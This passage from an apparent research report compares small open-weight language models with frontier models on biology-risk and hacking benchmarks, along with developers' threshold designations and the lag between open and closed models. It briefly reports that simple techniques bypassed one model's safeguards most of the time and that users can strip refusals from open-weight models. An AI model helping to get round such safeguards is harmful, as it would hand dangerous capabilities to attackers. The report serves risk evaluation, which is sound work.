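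Improvements to the system raise the results of large models as well as small ones, which limits how far AISLE's argument can close the gap between them. The argument still matters to anyone assessing an open-weight model, because nano-analyzer is free to download. A person with little security knowledge can now run a small model inside a search system designed by experts, and a test that gives the model only a plain prompt will understate what that person could find.

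A software developer has to deal with every report, including the false alarms, but an attacker needs only one real flaw and can ignore the rest. To find that flaw, the attacker must be able to judge the reports or test them. An experienced hacker with a small model could do this, and might save a good deal of time. A novice with 30 confidently worded reports, 29 of them wrong, would have little idea where to start.

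## Small models compared with the first models that crossed developers' thresholds

Claude Mythos Preview is hard for a small model to match, since it was among the strongest models of its time at hacking. The models that developers first treated as having reached a threshold are easier to match. The earliest of them date from 2025, so small models have had more than a year to catch up.

### The first designations

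| Model | Date | Developer's decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons | Precaution |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | July 2025 | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | High in cyber | Precaution |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Restricted release because of its hacking ability | Test results, without a formal threshold |
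| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | "High" for chemical and biological risks before safeguards | Test results |

Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for known weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models. OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent and, seven months later, about the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex.

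In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning alert threshold under its framework for hacking, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It did not conclude that either model had reached a Critical Capability Level.

Developers made the precautionary designations when they were no longer confident that a model was safe, which may be well before the model could help someone cause mass harm. If a small model matched Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, its developer should no longer assume that it is below the threshold.

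### Problems with the earliest models as yardsticks

Claude Opus 4 refused many of the questions needed for a comparison. In its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio reported that Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and more than half of the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. But the pathogen test that Meta used has 100 questions, and if Opus 4 answered fewer than ten of a set that size, each one would change its score by more than ten points. The questions it answered may also not be typical, because a model may refuse the hardest or most sensitive ones.

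Leaving out the refused questions scores the model on a smaller test determined by its refusals, and counting them as wrong understates its knowledge. Neither score is a good standard for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals and get an answer to every question.

OpenAI's o3 is a clearer point of comparison, though it was just below the threshold. OpenAI released it in April 2025, three months before ChatGPT agent, and judged it to be below High. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which covers 27 models and eight tests, found that o3 scored about twice as high as human virologists on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). A small model that did as well as o3 would therefore be close to the level at which OpenAI began to take precautions.

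The full VCT has 322 questions, some with images, while Meta used only the 101 that need no images. The expert baselines are almost the same, at 21.6% and 22.0%, but a model could score differently on each version. SecureBio reports separate results for the two.

### Small models beside designated ones

The closest comparison is with Muse Spark, because Meta ran the same three SecureBio tests on it and on Code World Model. For hacking, the table uses Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the two models performed about equally on its own short hacking tasks, and Kassianik and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 on the same Cybench challenges as two small models.

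| Test | Experts | Small model | Model treated as crossing, or its stand-in | Strong closed model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT), as Meta ran it | 22.0% | 23.8% (Code World Model) | 49.7% (Muse Spark) | Not comparable: about 61% on the full test (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Human pathogens | 31.0% | 31.2% (Code World Model) | 55.7% (Muse Spark) | 64.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Molecular biology | 33.0% | 32.7% (Code World Model) | 54.4% (Muse Spark) | 56.2% (GPT-5.5) |
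| Cybench, 39 challenges | No percentage baseline | 35.9% (Qwen 3.5 Flash) | 73.5% (GLM-5.2, for GPT-5.3-Codex) | More than 90% |

SecureBio measured the GPT-5.5 scores and Meta measured the others on the same two tests, so differences of a few points between those columns may come from differences in set-up. SecureBio has since opened a public dashboard and runs every model on it in the same configuration, which makes it better than developers' own reports for comparing models from different developers.

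Code World Model matched the experts on all three biology tests but fell far short of Muse Spark. A model can therefore match specialists on a written test and still be far below one that its developer considers dangerous.

Muse Glimmer, a newer small model, has come much closer. It scored at least 48.3% on a newer release of the human pathogen test, at most about seven points below Muse Spark's score on the earlier release. That gap is within Meta's margins of error for this test, so on this test Muse Glimmer may be about as capable as Muse Spark, which Meta rated "high". Meta's lower risk rating for Muse Glimmer may still be right, because Meta also based Muse Spark's rating on private tests.

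Closed models have also improved. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's flagship scored about 61% on the full VCT, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on VCT-v2, which SecureBio designed to be harder to answer by shortcuts, so cues in the answer options probably explain little of its score. In longer tasks, a version without biological safeguards rebuilt published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and the rebuilt tools achieved between 78% and 107% of the originals' published performance.

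The table leaves out WMDP, whose biology scores no longer separate strong small models from much larger ones.

ProtocolQA has two versions that are easily confused, one multiple-choice and one in which models write their own answers. *Biological Reasoning on BioAlchemy*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists scores of 52.8% for gpt-oss-20b, 46.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained for biology and 42.7% for Qwen3 8B. The gpt-oss-20b score matches 57 correct answers out of 108. If the test was multiple-choice, that score is about equal to Code World Model's 53%, which was below the human experts. If the models wrote their own answers, as in OpenAI's version, the score would be above OpenAI's median expert score of 42% and just below its stricter standard of 54%, a much more worrying result.

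### What equal scores leave out

Models with the same score can behave differently when they don't know something. Three SecureBio specialists spent about 22 hours in conversation with early versions of GPT-5.5 and found that these versions, unlike o3 and other earlier models, often admitted that they could not identify a specific fact. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b usually guesses. A beginner could more safely follow advice from a model that admits what it doesn't know than from one that guesses, even if both scored 50% on the VCT.

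A study with human participants also provides evidence against treating expert-level output as proof that a model has crossed a threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of whether a model the company had not yet released helped non-experts plan attacks. Most participants had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not completed a degree in the subject. One group planned with only a search engine, a second used the model from the start, and a third planned without the model and revised the plan with it the next day. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

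The design separates help in writing a plan from help in improving one that a person already has. Some plans written with the model received ratings for instruction equal to an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A model can give expert-quality explanations without significantly improving on what a non-expert could produce with the internet alone.

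The study tested one closed model, and its participants wrote plans instead of doing laboratory work, so it can't establish that small models are harmless. An earlier trial by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between teams with and without a language model, but it used models from the summer of 2023 and had only 15 teams, so it would probably have missed a modest effect.

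### The gap between the largest open models and closed ones

Most of the recent measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones concern hacking, and they cover models far larger than those reviewed here. GLM-5.2, for example, has 753 billion parameters, about 25 times the upper limit for a small model. Compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights take up about 377 gigabytes, while a top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory.

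AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that usually need more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber, and an open-weight model matched it on these tasks four months after its release.

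AISI also measured how far the models got through The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not the best closed model of its time. From the two kinds of test, AISI estimated the gap between open and closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

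The estimate is probably a little high, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models. AISI also has less confidence in the network result, which comes from fewer tests. An attempt could stall partway either because the model lacks a hacking skill or because it fails to keep a long plan going.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the best closed models in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

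| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target (of 41 flaws) | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network has no defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was built with a route to the end. The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the work, so the gap reflects a difference in ability rather than refusals.

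The ExploitBench result also shows why a gap measured in months can be misleading. Mythos Preview had taken full control in 21 of the 41 cases three months before Kimi K3 came out. Closed models gained this ability all at once, so an open model a few months behind could still lack it entirely.

Open models then closed much of that gap too. In September 2026, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, for Anthropic) reported that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in presenting open models as risky, but Epoch AI, in work listed on its *Open-weight models* page, also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working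 attacks before users had received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Longer attacks remain difficult for GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result for an open model.

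Based on its cyber index, which combines several tests, Epoch AI estimates that the best open model trails closed models by six to seven months, at the upper end of AISI's range (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the index. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165. The newest closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

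Epoch AI measured a shorter lag in general ability than in hacking. It found that the best open models of any size had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference is a reason not to use one lag to estimate the other.

There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports, citing TechCrunch, that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks. Reflection's virology scores for Beam and Kimi K3 are consistent with a short gap, since both were slightly higher than Muse Spark's in April. Both are large models, so these results don't show how quickly a 30-billion-parameter model could follow.

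### The lag on a single graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that anyone with one top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run models at home that were as good as the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared the models on two sets of difficult exam questions, an index combining several tests, and a ranking based on which answers people preferred.

An evaluator can measure such a lag by finding when the best closed model first matched the small model's score. The July 2025 version of Qwen3 30B-A3B had a preference rating of 1,382. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 1,367 in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 reached 1,398 that December, so by this measure the small model trailed by a little less than nine months.

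The measured lag depends heavily on the test. Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, had a higher preference rating than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which implies a lag of no more than ten months. But it scored 43% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, barely exceeding the 42% that a version of GPT-4 had reached in November 2023, about 16 months earlier. The lag also depends on how a test is run. Epoch AI's data give gpt-oss-20b 62% on GPQA Diamond, which o1-mini had reached 11 months earlier. OpenAI's own figure of 71.5% would shorten that lag.

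The general pattern continued in 2026. In April, Google reported that Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the 84% Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached in March 2025. This comparison is only rough, because scores on this test are close to their ceiling, so a closed model from 2026 can't score much higher than one from 2025.

Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer than benchmarks show. *How far behind are open models?* supports this for open models in general. Using 17 benchmarks, it found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions developers can't obtain, and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. It also found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, whereas AISI saw it shrink in hacking. These findings could differ because of the subject,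 the choice of tests or the models compared.

### Can the lag be applied to hazardous abilities?

If the 6-to-12-month lag applied to dangerous abilities, small models would have matched Claude Opus 4 between November 2025 and May 2026, and ChatGPT agent between January and July 2026. They would match GPT-5.3-Codex between August 2026 and February 2027. The published scores allow a rough check of these predictions.

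For practical biology, o3 is the reference model. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and the released version scored 48.1% on human pathogens in Meta's tests. Muse Glimmer reached at least that level 18 months after o3 came out. Code World Model had not reached it after five months. The lag for small models could be shorter than 18 months, since another small model may have reached that level before Muse Glimmer. This evidence comes from a single test, in two different releases, and is too weak to confirm or rule out Epoch AI's range.

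Small models seem to be further behind in hacking. Qwen 3.5 Flash solved 35.9% of Cybench in 2026, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved 30% under stricter limits in tests by Zhuo and colleagues. This suggests that small models are about a year behind closed models, and probably more given the stricter limits. Qwen 3.5 Flash also solved half as many challenges as GLM-5.2, the stand-in for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first High model in cyber. Small models would have to improve very quickly to match GPT-5.3-Codex by February 2027.

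There is good reason to expect hacking ability to follow general ability eventually, because gpt-oss-120b failed mostly because it was weak at long computer tasks in general. The security company XBOW has seen that weakness shrink in larger models. Its head of AI, Albert Ziegler, says in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) that cheaper models can now overtake the best ones if given more time, whereas half a year earlier an open model on a long task "would just get lost". The article calls these models smaller, but they include GLM-5.2 and several closed models of undisclosed size.

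Small models have made little progress in recalling obscure facts, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the lag carries over. If a biological task depends on such facts, small models could trail by years instead of months, unless the user supplies documents or a search tool.

The lag may also differ between subjects for reasons nobody has measured. AISI states that its hacking results allow no inferences about other abilities. This caution applies even more to an estimate based on exam questions and preference ratings, which don't test laboratory troubleshooting or network attacks.

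These lags mostly describe models as their developers released them. Someone who trains a small model further can shorten the lag for one task, as Zhuo and colleagues did for capture-the-flag challenges and Cisco did for locating flaws in code. A developer that uses the average lag to decide when to begin fully assessing its small models could therefore start too late for the abilities that people choose to train.
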